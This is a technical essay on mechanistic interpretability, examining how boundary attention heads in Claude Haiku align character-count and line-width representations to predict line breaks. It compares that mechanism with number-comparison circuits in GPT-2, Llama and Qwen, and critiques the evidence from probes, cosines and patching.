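In the residual stream, count and width probes are most similar when the two values are equal, but their cosine similarity reaches only about 0.25, so the two quantities lie in mostly separate directions. The weak match may come from heads that help compute both. A head that compared these vectors directly would get a weak signal that peaked too late, when the current line was already as long as the earlier one.

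After the boundary head's weights transform the probes, the highest cosine similarity is close to 1. The best matches pair count $i$ with width $i + d$ for a small positive offset $d$, as in the constructions of the previous section. The random head's chart has almost no structure, so not every head's weights produce this pattern from these probes, although a single control doesn't show how unusual boundary heads are.

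A cosine near 1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a head's weights can flatten a curve into very few dimensions. If both curves became overlapping arcs in one plane, most counts would point in the same direction as some width. The order of the matches is much less likely to be accidental, because count after count pairs with a slightly larger width.

### From a count of 42 to attention on a newline

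At "called", the last token of the aluminum prompt, the count is 42 and the limit is 50. But the two earlier lines have only 49 and 47 characters, so the differences available to the head are seven and five.

The head's query weights map the point for 42 on the count curve to the region where its key weights map widths slightly above 42. The keys of both newlines lie in or near that region, so both get high scores. The vectors of ordinary tokens such as "gallium" don't encode a line width, so these tokens should score lower.

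The three-frequency formula from the previous section gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose the head's offset is seven, it multiplies all scores by ten, and the other tokens together attract as much attention as one token with a score of 6. At "atomic", where the count is 19, the two newlines together receive about 3% of the attention. At "called", they receive 99%, divided almost evenly. These figures are illustrative, not measured on Haiku, but they show how a small change in the angle between two vectors can shift nearly all of the head's attention to the newlines.

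The OV circuit then copies information from each newline into the residual stream at "called", in proportion to the attention weight. The newline's vector doesn't change as the line fills up, so mainly the attention weight and the size of the head's output change from token to token. In Haiku, about a third of the way through the model's layers, this output activates features that detect the approaching end of the line, whatever the next word is. Later features combine these with the prediction of "aluminum" and raise the probability of a newline.

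Gurnee and colleagues left open how the model gets one limit from several earlier lines, and they did not study documents whose line width varies. The softmax would do some of the combining, because a newline with a poorly matching width gets little attention. But short lines, such as the last line of a paragraph, would cause false responses. If an earlier line had 12 characters, a head with an offset of seven should respond at a count of 5 on every later line, far from the real boundary. The model might avoid this by storing a more stable estimate on each newline than the length of one line, or later layers might discount the false response.

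### Other widths, other separators and secondary peaks

One head can handle many line widths because its weights shift the whole curve at once. Gurnee and colleagues note in a footnote that the mechanism also works for other separators, such as double newlines and vertical bars. This is plausible because the QK matrix only requires the length to appear in the same directions on each kind of separator, and the OV circuit can separately copy which separator it was.

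The ringing in the count curve also appears in the products of the transformed probes, as weaker bands away from the main one. In these bands, the head's score for the newline rises again even though many characters remain, so the head could respond near the start of a line. The researchers credit the softmax with making the model robust to this.

That explanation also requires other tokens to compete for the attention. Suppose the newline scores 10 at the main peak and 2 at a secondary one. If the other tokens together draw as much attention as one token scoring 6, the newline gets 98% of the attention at the main peak and 2% at the secondary one. If they draw only as much as one token scoring 1, the newline gets 73% at the secondary peak, and the head raises a false alarm. A long text easily meets the condition, because a hundred ordinary tokens scoring 1.4 each together draw about as much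 attention as one token scoring 6.

### What the probe directions stand for

These cosines show that the model compares the count with the width only if four premises hold. The probe directions must represent what the head reads, cosine similarity must predict the attention score, the offset must be roughly constant across widths, and the alignment must cause the model to break the line.

A probe's weights are used to detect a value, and they need not resemble the activation that contains it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) formalize this difference in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If we change the coordinates of the residual stream with a matrix $A$, an activation $h$ becomes $Ah$, while a probe $w$ has to become $A^{-\top}w$ to give the same reading. Probes and activations are therefore different kinds of object, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length.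 A head's query weights normally act on activations, so applying them to a probe treats the probe as if it were an activation.

A probe's direction can differ substantially from the direction in which the activation moves as the count rises. Suppose that a higher count moves the activation along a first axis, $(1, 0)$, and that the noise on this axis has a correlation of 0.8 with equally strong noise on a second axis. The best linear detector uses the second axis to cancel some of the noise, so it points along $(1, -0.8)$, 39 degrees away from the activation's movement. In the line-breaking data, a count of 120 also occurs only in text with wide lines, so the probe for 120 may partly detect wide text.

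In Haiku, the count probes, the average activations and the feature decoders all show the same ringing, so the three families have much the same internal shape, but they may not point in the same directions. A simple check would be to pass the average activations through the head's weights and see whether the same band appears, but the published charts use only the probes.

The check has been easier in an open model, where anyone can record a head's queries and keys. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) reports it for heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that track how much of a string remains. The prompts contained random strings of equal length, from 5 to 49 characters. The researchers took keys from the delimiter that closed the second string and queries from each position in the third, then subtracted each set's average. The keys and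 queries lay on similar curves, and they matched best when the position in the third string corresponded to the length of the second. This is good evidence that the geometry isn't just an artefact of probing, though it comes from another model and task, and two of the paper's three authors also worked on the Haiku study.

A result from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B is a reason for more caution. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used probes to find three directions that describe the count as a helix. Fine-tuning the model on line breaking lowered its average error from 13.5 characters to 4.6, but copying only the improved values along those three directions into the original model lowered the error only to 12.9. They also fine-tuned a second model only to sharpen the helix, and recovered much of its gain by copying either a different low-dimensional subspace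 or activations from later layers.

The count clearly mattered in that model, since deleting the three main components of its curve sharply increased the error. But most of the improvement from fine-tuning lay outside the directions the probes identified. The experiment doesn't isolate a comparing head, and some of the improvement may have come from better use of the line width. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that probes capture everything later layers use.

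### From cosines to attention

An attention score is the cosine of the angle between the query and the key, multiplied by their lengths. The query's length scales all scores at the current token equally, so it makes attention more or less concentrated without changing which newline ranks first. The key's length can change the ranking, so a newline with a cosine of 0.9 and a key 20% longer than average outranks one with a cosine of 1 and a key of average length.

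Yao and colleagues raise a more basic problem with cosines inside a head. In ordinary dot-product attention, multiplying the query weights by any invertible matrix and the key weights by its inverse transpose leaves every attention score unchanged but generally changes the cosines. For example, a query $(1, 1)$ and a key $(1, 1)$ have a score of 2 and a cosine of 1. Stretching the query's first coordinate tenfold and shrinking the key's by the same factor gives $(10, 1)$ and $(0.1, 1)$. The score is still 2, but the cosine drops to about 0.2.

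Two models that behave identically could therefore produce very different charts. The value near 1 depends on the particular weights Haiku learned, and a different choice of coordinates could also move the position of the best match. The figure of 0.25 isn't affected, because the rescaling doesn't change the residual stream. For the head itself, the unnormalised product $p_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, r_k$ would be safer to report, since it is the same for every equivalent pair of query and key weights.

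Token position may matter too. Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on their tokens' positions. The attention score then depends on the number of tokens between the newline and the current word, as well as on the contents of those two tokens. If Haiku uses rotary embeddings, multiplying probes by the query and key weights leaves out this effect.

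Besides the cosines, Gurnee and colleagues measured the proportion of attention that the boundary heads give to the newline at each number of characters remaining. Key lengths, competing tokens and everything else in the residual stream affect this measurement, so it directly tests whether the alignment predicts attention. Each head's response peaked at a certain distance from the end of the line, as predicted from its weights. This also makes the objection about probes less serious in practice, because badly misleading directions would probably have predicted the wrong pattern.

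### How constant the offset is

The paper reports the head's offset as an average over the best matches in each row of its chart. An average of five characters could come from a constant offset of five, or from one that grows from three on short lines to seven on long ones. Some growth would be unsurprising, given the uneven spacing of the count curve.

The attention measurements don't show whether the offset drifts with line width, because they group tokens by characters remaining across different widths. A drifting offset would broaden the combined peak, but so would noise in the count. Haiku's accuracy at every tested width is indirect evidence that the model as a whole has no large uncorrected drift, although the offset in a single head could still drift.

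The existing charts contain enough information for a better test, which is to plot the best-matching width against the count and fit a line. A slope of 1 would mean that the offset is constant, while a slope of 1.05 would mean that it grows by five characters between counts of 40 and 140. Until someone reports that slope, "a fixed offset" is best read as an approximation for this head.

### Whether the alignment causes the line break

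The causal experiments in Haiku edit quantities before and after the boundary head. Changing the count in early layers changes whether the model breaks the line. Gurnee and colleagues later did the same with the estimate of characters remaining, which the boundary heads help to produce. Both edits are to the residual stream, and none of the paper's experiments edits a boundary head's query or key weights or replaces the line width on a newline.

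Editing the count affects every component that uses it, so the effect on the newline can't be attributed solely to the QK matrix that the boundary head uses to compare the count with the width. The head probably has a causal role, because its weights align these two quantities, its attention varies as expected from that alignment, and its output activates features that matter for the line break. This evidence doesn't measure how much of the behaviour depends on the alignment.

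Another experiment disturbed the counting by editing the prompt. Some of the heads that count characters normally attend from one newline to the previous one, but in git diffs, which list changes to code, the researchers saw them attend to the marker "@@" instead. Inserting this marker into the aluminum prompt without changing the line length drew some of these heads' attention and disrupted the newline prediction.

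They then tried 180 different two-character sequences. Most lowered the newline's probability moderately and usually left it as the top prediction, while a few, mostly related to code or delimiters, strongly disrupted the prediction. The size of the effect correlated with how much the sequence distracted the counting heads. This supports the account of how the model measures lengths, but it provides little evidence about the comparison itself, because the counting heads supply the boundary head's inputs.

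The best causal evidence for the width again comes from Llama. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the 70-billion-parameter model two strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, then replaced the activations at their closing delimiters with activations from prompts whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that a third string would end at roughly the shorter length. Changing the length stored on the delimiters is therefore enough to change where the model expects a string to end. But like the experiments on Haiku's count, this one changes an input to the comparing heads and leaves their weights unchanged.

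Researchers have edited attention more directly in other settings. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how heads come to specialise, edited heads that help resolve ambiguous words. It either set their query and key weights to zero, which removes any preference based on content, or reset them to their values after the first training step. It used matched heads from the same layer as controls. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes a finer intervention, which swaps only part of a key inside the head's own space and compares the effect with that of swapping a random part. The same method could replace the width in a newline's key for a boundary head without changing what any other head receives.

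The strongest test would be to change the offset by editing the head's query weights to shift the count curve by five characters, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The head should then attend to the newline five characters earlier at every line width, and the features it activates should also respond earlier. The line break might move by less than five characters, because the output of Haiku's other boundary heads would still reflect the original distance.

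## Why several heads with different offsets are needed

A boundary head's attention to the newline rises as the line fills up, peaks when the characters remaining match the head's offset, and then falls. Any level of attention below the peak can therefore correspond to two distances from the end of the line. Gurnee and colleagues found that boundary head 0 in Haiku produces similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. A model with only this head couldn't tell whether "aluminum" fits, because the word and the space before it take up nine characters, which fit into 17 but not into 5.

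### How one head confuses two distances

A head's output depends on where it attends and on what its OV circuit copies from there. Let $w$ be the share of attention on the newlines, $n$ the vector the head copies from them, and $b$ the average vector it copies from all other tokens. The output is

$$o = w\,n + (1-w)\,b = b + w\,(n-b)$$

In fixed-width text, the earlier lines have similar widths, so $n$ hardly changes as the current line fills up. If $b$ doesn't change much either, the output always lies on the segment between $b$ and $n$, at a position determined only by $w$. Two distances with the same $w$ then give the same output, and later layers can't distinguish them from this output alone.

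A single head also has uneven resolution, because its output hardly changes near the peak. The attention score is almost flat there, and the softmax can flatten the response further. If the newline has a share $w$ of the attention and its score rises by a small amount $\delta$, its share rises by about $w(1-w)\,\delta$. A rise of 0.1 in the score therefore adds about 2.5 percentage points when the newline has half of the attention, but only about 0.1 points when it has 99%.

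A boundary head is therefore most informative where its response curve is steep. Head 0's output varies strongly from 0 to 10 characters remaining and again from 15 to 20, but less in between. A symmetric response that peaks at 11 would have roughly this shape and would take the same value at 5 and 17.

### Three straight outputs and one bent curve

The same layer of Haiku contains three boundary heads with different offsets. The researchers measured the size of each head's output with another set of probes, one for each count of remaining characters below 40. The heads' response curves overlap and peak at different distances from the end of the line. Haiku has such groups in several layers, usually of about three heads with similar relative offsets. The countdown heads that Dunefsky and colleagues found in Llama also form a group of three in one layer.

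The offsets can differ in sign as well as in size. In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues show one boundary head that keeps the count and width curves aligned, so it matches equal values best. Another shifts the count towards larger widths, and a third shifts it towards smaller ones. This third head matches best when the current line is already longer than an earlier one, which can happen because earlier lines are often shorter than the limit. In the aluminum prompt, the second line has 47 characters, so a third line of 48 would be longer but still within the limit.

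Such a head probably also helps on shorter lines. Its response is still rising when the line ends, so it doesn't give the same output at two different distances. But it couldn't replace the other heads, because the softmax makes its response nearly flat wherever the newline's share of attention is close to 0 or 1.

Of the three heads, head 1's output varies most between 10 and 20 characters remaining, and head 2's between 5 and 15. Together with head 0's ranges, these cover the whole span from 0 to 20. Only head 0 varies strongly over the last five characters, while two heads do so over every other stretch of five.

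Two principal components capture 92% of the variance in the characters-remaining representation, whereas it takes six to capture 95% for the character count. The number of characters remaining covers a much smaller range, so fewer dimensions provide enough resolution. In the plane of those two components, each head's output lies close to a straight line, but the sum of the three outputs follows a curve on which the values are evenly spaced.

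An example with illustrative numbers shows how straight outputs can add up to a bent curve. Suppose each head's attention to the newline is 1 at its peak and falls by 0.1 for every character of distance from the peak, until it reaches zero. Head A peaks at 5 characters remaining, head B at 11 and head C at 17. Head A writes to the right along the horizontal axis of a plane, head C writes to the left along the same axis, and head B writes upwards. The sum of their outputs is then the point (A − C, B):

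| Characters remaining | Head A | Head B | Head C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | (0.6, 0) |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | (1.0, 0.4) |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | (0.4, 0.8) |
| 13 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | (−0.4, 0.8) |
| 17 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | (−1.0, 0.4) |
| 21 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | (−0.6, 0) |

Head A has the same output at 1 and 9 characters remaining, head B at 5 and 17, and head C at 13 and 21. The sum of the three outputs is different in every row. From 1 to 21 characters remaining, the sum follows an arch from right to left that never crosses itself.

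The different directions matter as much as the different offsets. If all three heads wrote to the right, their outputs would sum to 1.4 at both 5 and 17 characters remaining, so the sum could not distinguish the two values. Heads A and B would be enough to separate them, but without head C, only head B's output would change between 15 and 21 characters remaining, and neither output would change beyond 21.

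Gurnee and colleagues argue that a single head could not produce such a bend. Its output is a weighted average of vectors from the tokens it attends to, passed through a linear map, so the curvature already in those vectors limits the curvature of the output. Averages of two vectors lie on a line segment, but averages of three can lie anywhere in a triangle, so a head that shifted its attention among three kinds of token could still trace a bent path. A boundary head can do little of this because its attention moves mainly between the newlines, whose vectors are much alike, and everything else.

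The heads that count characters follow the same pattern. In layer 0, each head's output looks like a straight ray in the first three principal components, and only the sum of the outputs is curved. In layer 1, each head's output is curved too, because its input already contains the curve from layer 0. After finding the first boundary head, the researchers used the argument for several heads to predict that others would supply the missing curvature, and then found them.

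The argument assumes that MLPs contribute little to the representation. An MLP can bend a straight path, but if it receives the same input at 5 and 17 characters remaining, it produces the same output for both.

### Changing the estimate directly

Gurnee and colleagues tested the characters-remaining plane in the same two ways as the character count. Deleting the plane had a large effect on the loss only when the next token was a newline. At the last token of the aluminum prompt, they patched in the average activation for a different number of characters remaining, and this changed the model's prediction of a newline. In this test, they counted the space needed as ten characters instead of nine, because the full stop after "aluminum" also has to fit on the line.

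This edit changes the result of the comparison, rather than one of its inputs as editing the count does, so it is good evidence that later layers use an estimate of the difference rather than just the separate count and width. It doesn't show how much of that estimate comes from the three heads, since boundary heads in other layers may contribute to the same plane.

Patching a subspace can give a misleading result. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes directions that combine two components. One varies with the quantity but doesn't affect the output, and the other could affect the output but is normally dormant. Patching along this direction can activate a pathway that the model doesn't ordinarily use. The ablation makes this a less likely explanation of the patching result for the characters remaining, because deleting a dormant component should have little effect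 on the output.

The effect of patching part of a state should also be compared with the effect of patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In their example, a sentiment task for Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a learned direction moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole state did.

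Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of this excess to training objectives that reward a larger effect. The characters-remaining plane comes from principal component analysis, which doesn't use the output, so its selection doesn't have this bias. But a large effect from the plane would not alone show that it holds most of the information about the distance. The effect of patching the whole activation would provide a reference for comparison.

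### From the distance to the decision

Whether the line should end depends on the length of the next word as well as the number of characters remaining. With eight characters left, "tin" fits and "aluminum" doesn't, but the boundary heads activate the same features in both cases because those features don't depend on the next word's length.

The number of characters remaining on a line is also useful after the line has ended. Some features represent how much room was left, which helps predict the next word, because a word short enough to fit would normally have gone on the previous line.

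To find where the decision takes place, Gurnee and colleagues used an attribution graph, a map of how features on one prompt raise or lower each other and the output. The most influential feature in the graph for the aluminum prompt is a break predictor, a late feature that responds when the next word would go past the limit. Its two strongest inputs are a boundary feature and a feature that promotes the word "aluminum". The break predictor raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum". Other features, called break suppressors, respond when the next token only just fits and make a newline less likely.

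The researchers also examined the geometry of this step, at about 90% of the model's depth. They averaged the activations for each number of characters remaining and for each length of the next token, and their projections show values from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces and are only moderately curved. As a simplification, treat them as straight lines along perpendicular unit vectors $a$ and $b$. With $r$ characters remaining and a next token of length $\ell$, the combined vector is $x = r\,a + \ell\,b$, and one linear readout gives the difference:

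$$(a-b)\cdot x = r - \ell$$

The token fits if this number is zero or more. For "aluminum" it is 8 − 9 = −1, and for "tin" it is 8 − 4 = 4. A plane halfway between −1 and 0 separates all the cases that fit from all those that don't. (The paper gives $i - j \ge 0$ as the condition for breaking the line, where $i$ is the characters remaining and $j$ the token length. By these definitions it is the condition for fitting, but the plane is the same.)

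Nearly straight lines are enough here because the decision needs only a threshold, while a boundary head needs a peak at a chosen difference. Both quantities are also in the same token's residual stream, so no attention head has to bring them together.

The two directions do not have to be exactly perpendicular. If they meet at an angle $\theta$, a difference of one character moves the vector by $\sin(\theta/2)$ relative to the best separating plane. This distance is 0.71 at 90 degrees and 0.26 at 30 degrees, so a smaller angle makes the decision more sensitive to noise. If the directions coincide, the distance is zero, and a nine-character token with eight characters remaining produces the same vector as an eight-character token with nine remaining. Opposite directions would give the largest distance, 1, but the vector would preserve only the difference between the two quantities, so later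 layers could not recover either quantity on its own.

On real data, the separating plane predicts with an AUC of 0.91 whether the next token should be a newline. A randomly chosen position before a newline therefore scores higher than a randomly chosen other position 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the error comes from reducing the activations to three dimensions, and some from Haiku's imperfect predictions of the next token. The researchers also grouped the activations by the length of the actual next non-newline token, so the label was wrong wherever the model predicted a token of another length.

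An AUC of 0.91 is far too low for reliable line breaking. Tokens average about 4.5 characters, so in lines of 50 characters about one token in eleven comes just before a newline. If the test covers whole lines, and the scores for line ends and other positions follow normal distributions with equal spread, a cutoff that catches 80 of 100 line ends would also flag about 150 of the 1,000 other positions. Haiku predicts newlines in the right places with high probability, so the plane probably captures only part of what the model uses. The evidence for the plane is also correlational, since the paper reports no experiment that moves activations across it.

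The plane compares the characters remaining with the length of the next token, which is not enough for words of more than one token. The right decision depends on everything up to the next place where the line can break. If a tokenizer split "aluminum" into "alum" and "inum", the first part and its space would take five characters and fit into the remaining eight, although the whole word would not. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the model must handle such words in some additional way, which they did not find. Some break predictors do take account of more than one token. When a word is too long for the line, they can respond at the zero-width marker that comes before the word and capitalises it.

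The model may also predict several plausible next words of different lengths. A general solution would move the probability of every word that doesn't fit to the newline and leave the other words' probabilities unchanged. Haiku does not seem to do this, because its predictions at the end of a line differ considerably from its predictions for the same text without newlines. But removing the newlines also changes the context, so some difference is likely under any mechanism. Some break predictors and suppressors also make long tokens less likely in general, so if the model mispredicts the next token and continues the line, it is more likely to choose one that fits.

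## Other ways a transformer compares things, and how to tell them apart

Many attention heads respond to a relation between two tokens, but few of them measure a difference. A head compares two quantities by curve alignment if it meets four conditions:

1. Two ordered quantities, such as lengths or counts, are present at different tokens.
2. The activations for each quantity lie on a curve.
3. The head's QK matrix aligns the two curves at a roughly constant offset.
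4. The head's attention follows the difference between the quantities when both vary.

The quantities must be ordered for there to be a difference to measure, and their representations must be curved for the score to peak at an intermediate difference. The condition on the QK matrix rules out heads that act on a comparison made elsewhere in the model, and the condition on attention rules out heads that respond to only one quantity. For example, if every test text has lines of 50 characters, a head that responds only to the character count looks the same as one that responds to the number of characters remaining.

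Haiku's boundary heads come closest to meeting all four, although Gurnee and colleagues sorted their attention measurements by characters remaining rather than by count and width separately. Several better-known mechanisms resemble these heads in some respects.

### Heads that respond to a match or a mismatch

An induction head helps a model continue a repeated passage. If the text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the head attends from the second "A" to "B" and copies "B" into the prediction. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, examined how this works in Haiku. Their example text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off at "Aunt Mary", and the model predicts "Sue". At the second "Mary", the query has a feature for that name, and the key at "Sue" has a feature for a token that follows "Mary". The QK matrix gives this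 pair of features a high score.

With a similar text about an Aunt Sally, the researchers scaled down the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name on the key side, only inside the QK circuits of the heads involved (roughly 3 to 10% of all heads). The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This edit changes what a head compares and leaves the rest of the residual stream alone, and one like it is still missing for the boundary heads.

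The match can be looser than a repeated word. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Haiku that, in one poem, attends from "gleam" to the newline after "dream", because a query feature for the vowel sound interacts with a key feature for a newline after that sound. Other heads match words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle". Names and sounds have no order, so these heads don't meet the first condition.

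The distinction is harder to see when an induction head matches numbers. If the head matches only identical numbers, 18 and 90 should be equally poor matches for 17, whereas a curve comparison with an offset of zero would favour 18. But the head will probably attend somewhat to 18 in either case, because models often represent neighbouring numbers by similar vectors. A researcher would therefore need to measure the head's response to a whole range of numbers.

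Luger and colleagues also found a head in Haiku that responds to a mismatch, a behavior they call same-set suppression. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and claimed all were in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

The head's weights produce this preference. The researchers computed queries for countries and keys for cities in short neutral sentences, and subtracted each set's average. A country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, before the head's weights act, countries and their own cities had a mean similarity of +0.17, so the head reverses the sign. The size of a cosine inside a head depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, as the objection by Yao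 and colleagues shows, but its sign does not.

After the softmax, the odd one out gets more attention than the others. If the attention scores were ten times these average cosines, the foreign city would get about 97% of the attention going to the five cities. This calculation is only illustrative, but it shows how a head can select an item by lowering the scores of all the others.

Like the evidence for the boundary head, this evidence compares two sets of vectors before and after the head's weights act on them. But country membership is categorical, so it has no order or offset. The similarities with foreign cities are all near zero, with no sign that cities in neighbouring countries score differently from more distant ones.

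The account is also incomplete. In ordinary text, Luger and colleagues found the head attending from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a", in a passage about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had written Zambian features onto "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, while the median for 51 other African countries was 0.27. Suppression explains why attention is so low for Zambia, but not why it is so much higher for Ivory Coast than for most other countries. Other examples don't fit the pattern clearly, and the researchers think they have isolated only part of what the head does with places.

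Kamath and colleagues found that Haiku uses both kinds of head when asked whether a banana is a given colour. It answers "Yes" for yellow and "No" for red. Concordance heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and discordance heads do so when they don't. Each group's OV circuit then activates features that lead to the corresponding answer.

To test this, the researchers took the prompt about a yellow banana and edited only the query-side input to these heads, strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also reverse the answer, although turning "No" into "Yes" through concordance heads required larger changes. This may be because several properties have to match for a "Yes", while one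 clear mismatch is enough for a "No".

The same heads also help check whether 18 + 5 = 23, which is closer to a comparison of quantities. At "23", the query has features for numbers separated by an interval of 5, and the key at the second number has features for 5. Together, these features raise the concordance heads' score and lower the discordance heads' score. Replacing the 5 with 6 reverses both effects. The researchers saw no clear evidence that the model computes the sum and then compares it with 23.

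The two quantities here, an interval and a number, are ordered and at different tokens. But the interval is already a feature of the query, so the head matches it with the stated number and does not subtract 18 from 23 itself. Kamath and colleagues don't report whether the two quantities lie on curves that the head aligns, or whether attention falls off gradually as the stated number moves away from the interval, so the last three conditions remain untested.

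In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found similar heads in four small open models. They gave the models short word problems with an error either in the sum ("5 + 8 = 16") or in the final answer ("5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples"). To detect these errors, the models relied heavily on what the paper calls consistency heads, which check whether the numbers written in the solution agree on the surface. Replacing the activations of a few of these heads was enough to control the models' verdicts. The check happens in the middle layers, before the models have fully computed the sum. The paper shows the heads' attention averaged over 5,000 prompts, and this average can't reveal whether they treat an answer that is off by one differently from one that is off by six.

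### What the eigenvalues of a QK matrix reveal

Kamath and colleagues also found a difference between the two groups that doesn't depend on features. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ tend to be positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only rescales, by a factor called its eigenvalue. If $x$ is an eigenvector of length 1 with a real eigenvalue $\lambda$, then

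$$x^{\top} W_{QK}\, x = \lambda$$

Two tokens that share this direction therefore raise the score if $\lambda$ is positive and lower it if $\lambda$ is negative. Mostly positive eigenvalues suggest that a head attends to tokens resembling the current one.

The same test would miss an ideal boundary head. In the construction given earlier, $W_{QK} = U R_d^{\top} V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ contain the directions for the count and the width. If all the count's directions are perpendicular to all the width's, then $V^{\top}U = 0$ and

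$$W_{QK}^2 = U R_d^{\top}\,(V^{\top} U)\,R_d^{\top} V^{\top} = 0$$

If a head's matrix squares to zero, all its eigenvalues are zero, no matter how sharply the head's score peaks at its offset. In Haiku, the two quantities lie in mostly separate directions, so we could learn little about the comparison from the eigenvalues.

If the two curves shared one plane instead, the rotation would have eigenvalues $\cos\omega d \pm i\sin\omega d$. For a small offset, their real part is positive, as it is for a head that matches equal values. The signs of the eigenvalues thus help us recognise agreement and disagreement, but we can't use them to detect or rule out a comparison at an offset.

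### Rotation by token distance

The rotary position embeddings mentioned earlier have almost the same algebra as the circular version of curve alignment. If $q$ is the query at position $m$ and $\kappa$ the key at position $n$, both before the rotation, the score is

$$(R_m q)\cdot(R_n \kappa) = q^{\top} R_{n-m}\,\kappa$$

The rotation depends only on $n - m$, the distance between the tokens, and not on their content. If $q$ and $\kappa$ hardly vary, the score is a sum of waves in that distance and can peak at a particular distance, such as nine tokens back.

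Such a head responds to a difference between two ordered quantities, but the quantities are positions, which the architecture supplies. As Kamath and colleagues point out, this positional information need not be present in the residual stream. The head has no learned curves to align, so it fails the conditions on the curves and the QK matrix. (Heads that shift learned position vectors are a different case and may meet the definition.)

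In line breaking, the two mechanisms can look alike. A line of 50 characters has about eleven tokens, so a head that attends to a newline nine or ten tokens back would seem to detect that the line is about to end. But on lines of 100 characters, the same head would respond when the line was less than half full. Telling the mechanisms apart requires testing several line widths, or text with unusually long or short tokens.

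### Greater-than in GPT-2

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) traced a number comparison through GPT-2 small in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* and found that attention did little of the comparing. They gave the model sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible continuation is any two-digit number above 32. On average, the total probability the model assigned to years after the start year was 81.7 percentage points higher than the total for the other years.

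To find the components responsible, the researchers changed the start year to one ending in 01, but only along a chosen path through the model. If a component on that path uses the start year, it then also favours years between 01 and 32, and the model's performance drops. They found the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9. When only this circuit received the true year and most of the rest of the model received 01, the difference in probability was still 72.7 points. When the inputs were swapped, it fell to −36.6.

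The heads attend from the end of the sentence to the start year, and their outputs promote that year above every other token. They therefore copy the start year to the end of the sentence. The outputs of MLPs 9 and 10 promote exactly the years after the start year, and MLP 11 promotes roughly the next fifty. MLP 8 affects the output mostly through the later MLPs. The ten most important neurons in MLP 10 together roughly compute greater-than, though no single neuron does.

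This circuit fails the first condition because the text contains only one of the two quantities, the start year. The other is each possible end year, which exists only as a candidate output, so no second token's key could hold it. The circuit also fails the attention condition. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which uses the circuit as a test case, describes the heads as attending to the start year regardless of its value.

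In two principal components, the representations of the years appear in order, running clockwise. But deleting those components had little effect, and removing all linearly readable information about the year from the heads' output lowered the probability difference only to 64.7 points. Hanna and colleagues concluded that they had not shown that this ordering matters, and that the MLPs might work partly like a lookup table. The circuit also leads GPT-2 to wrongly predict a later year when a sentence gives the year a war ended and the model has to fill in the year it started.

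*Beyond Components* (2025), a later analysis that breaks attention heads down into singular vectors, describes the circuit's head 9 in layer 6 differently, as carrying out numerical discrimination. Its measurements show that the head's attention is highly concentrated, but we would also expect this from a head that only copies the start year.

### Number comparison in later models

GPT-2 small is a weak model, and its task has only one number to attend to. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) avoids both limitations by asking Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a far more capable open model, for the larger of two numbers in the prompt. The numbers lie on a visibly curved path in the model's activations, so the task has everything that comparison by curve alignment would need.

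The model doesn't use it that way. A single head in layer 14 attends from the second number to the first, whatever the first number is, and copies its size. At the second number's token, the residual stream then holds approximately

$$x = f_1(y_1)\,v_1 + f_2(y_2)\,v_2$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are nearly perpendicular directions, and the functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ convert each number into a distance along its direction. Both numbers are now at one token, and MLPs can compare them.

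This happens in two steps. Some neurons in the layer 14 MLP compute which number is larger, but only within a limited range of values. Others detect when the numbers are in a particular range or close together. Neurons in the next MLP combine these local results into one that covers the whole range, and the model stores this combined result along a single direction. Freezing twelve neurons across the two layers greatly weakened the effect of edits to the plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$.

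The model encodes the result of the comparison as the position of the larger number, not its value. Inserting activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into a prompt with 3 and 10 made the model answer 3, because those activations marked the first position as holding the larger number.

In the last step of line breaking, Haiku similarly represents the characters remaining and the next token's length along nearly perpendicular directions at the same token. A model could also handle the earlier step this way, by copying the line width from the newline and having an MLP do the comparison. Line breaking therefore doesn't require curve alignment, so the evidence that Haiku uses it has to come from the boundary heads' weights and attention.

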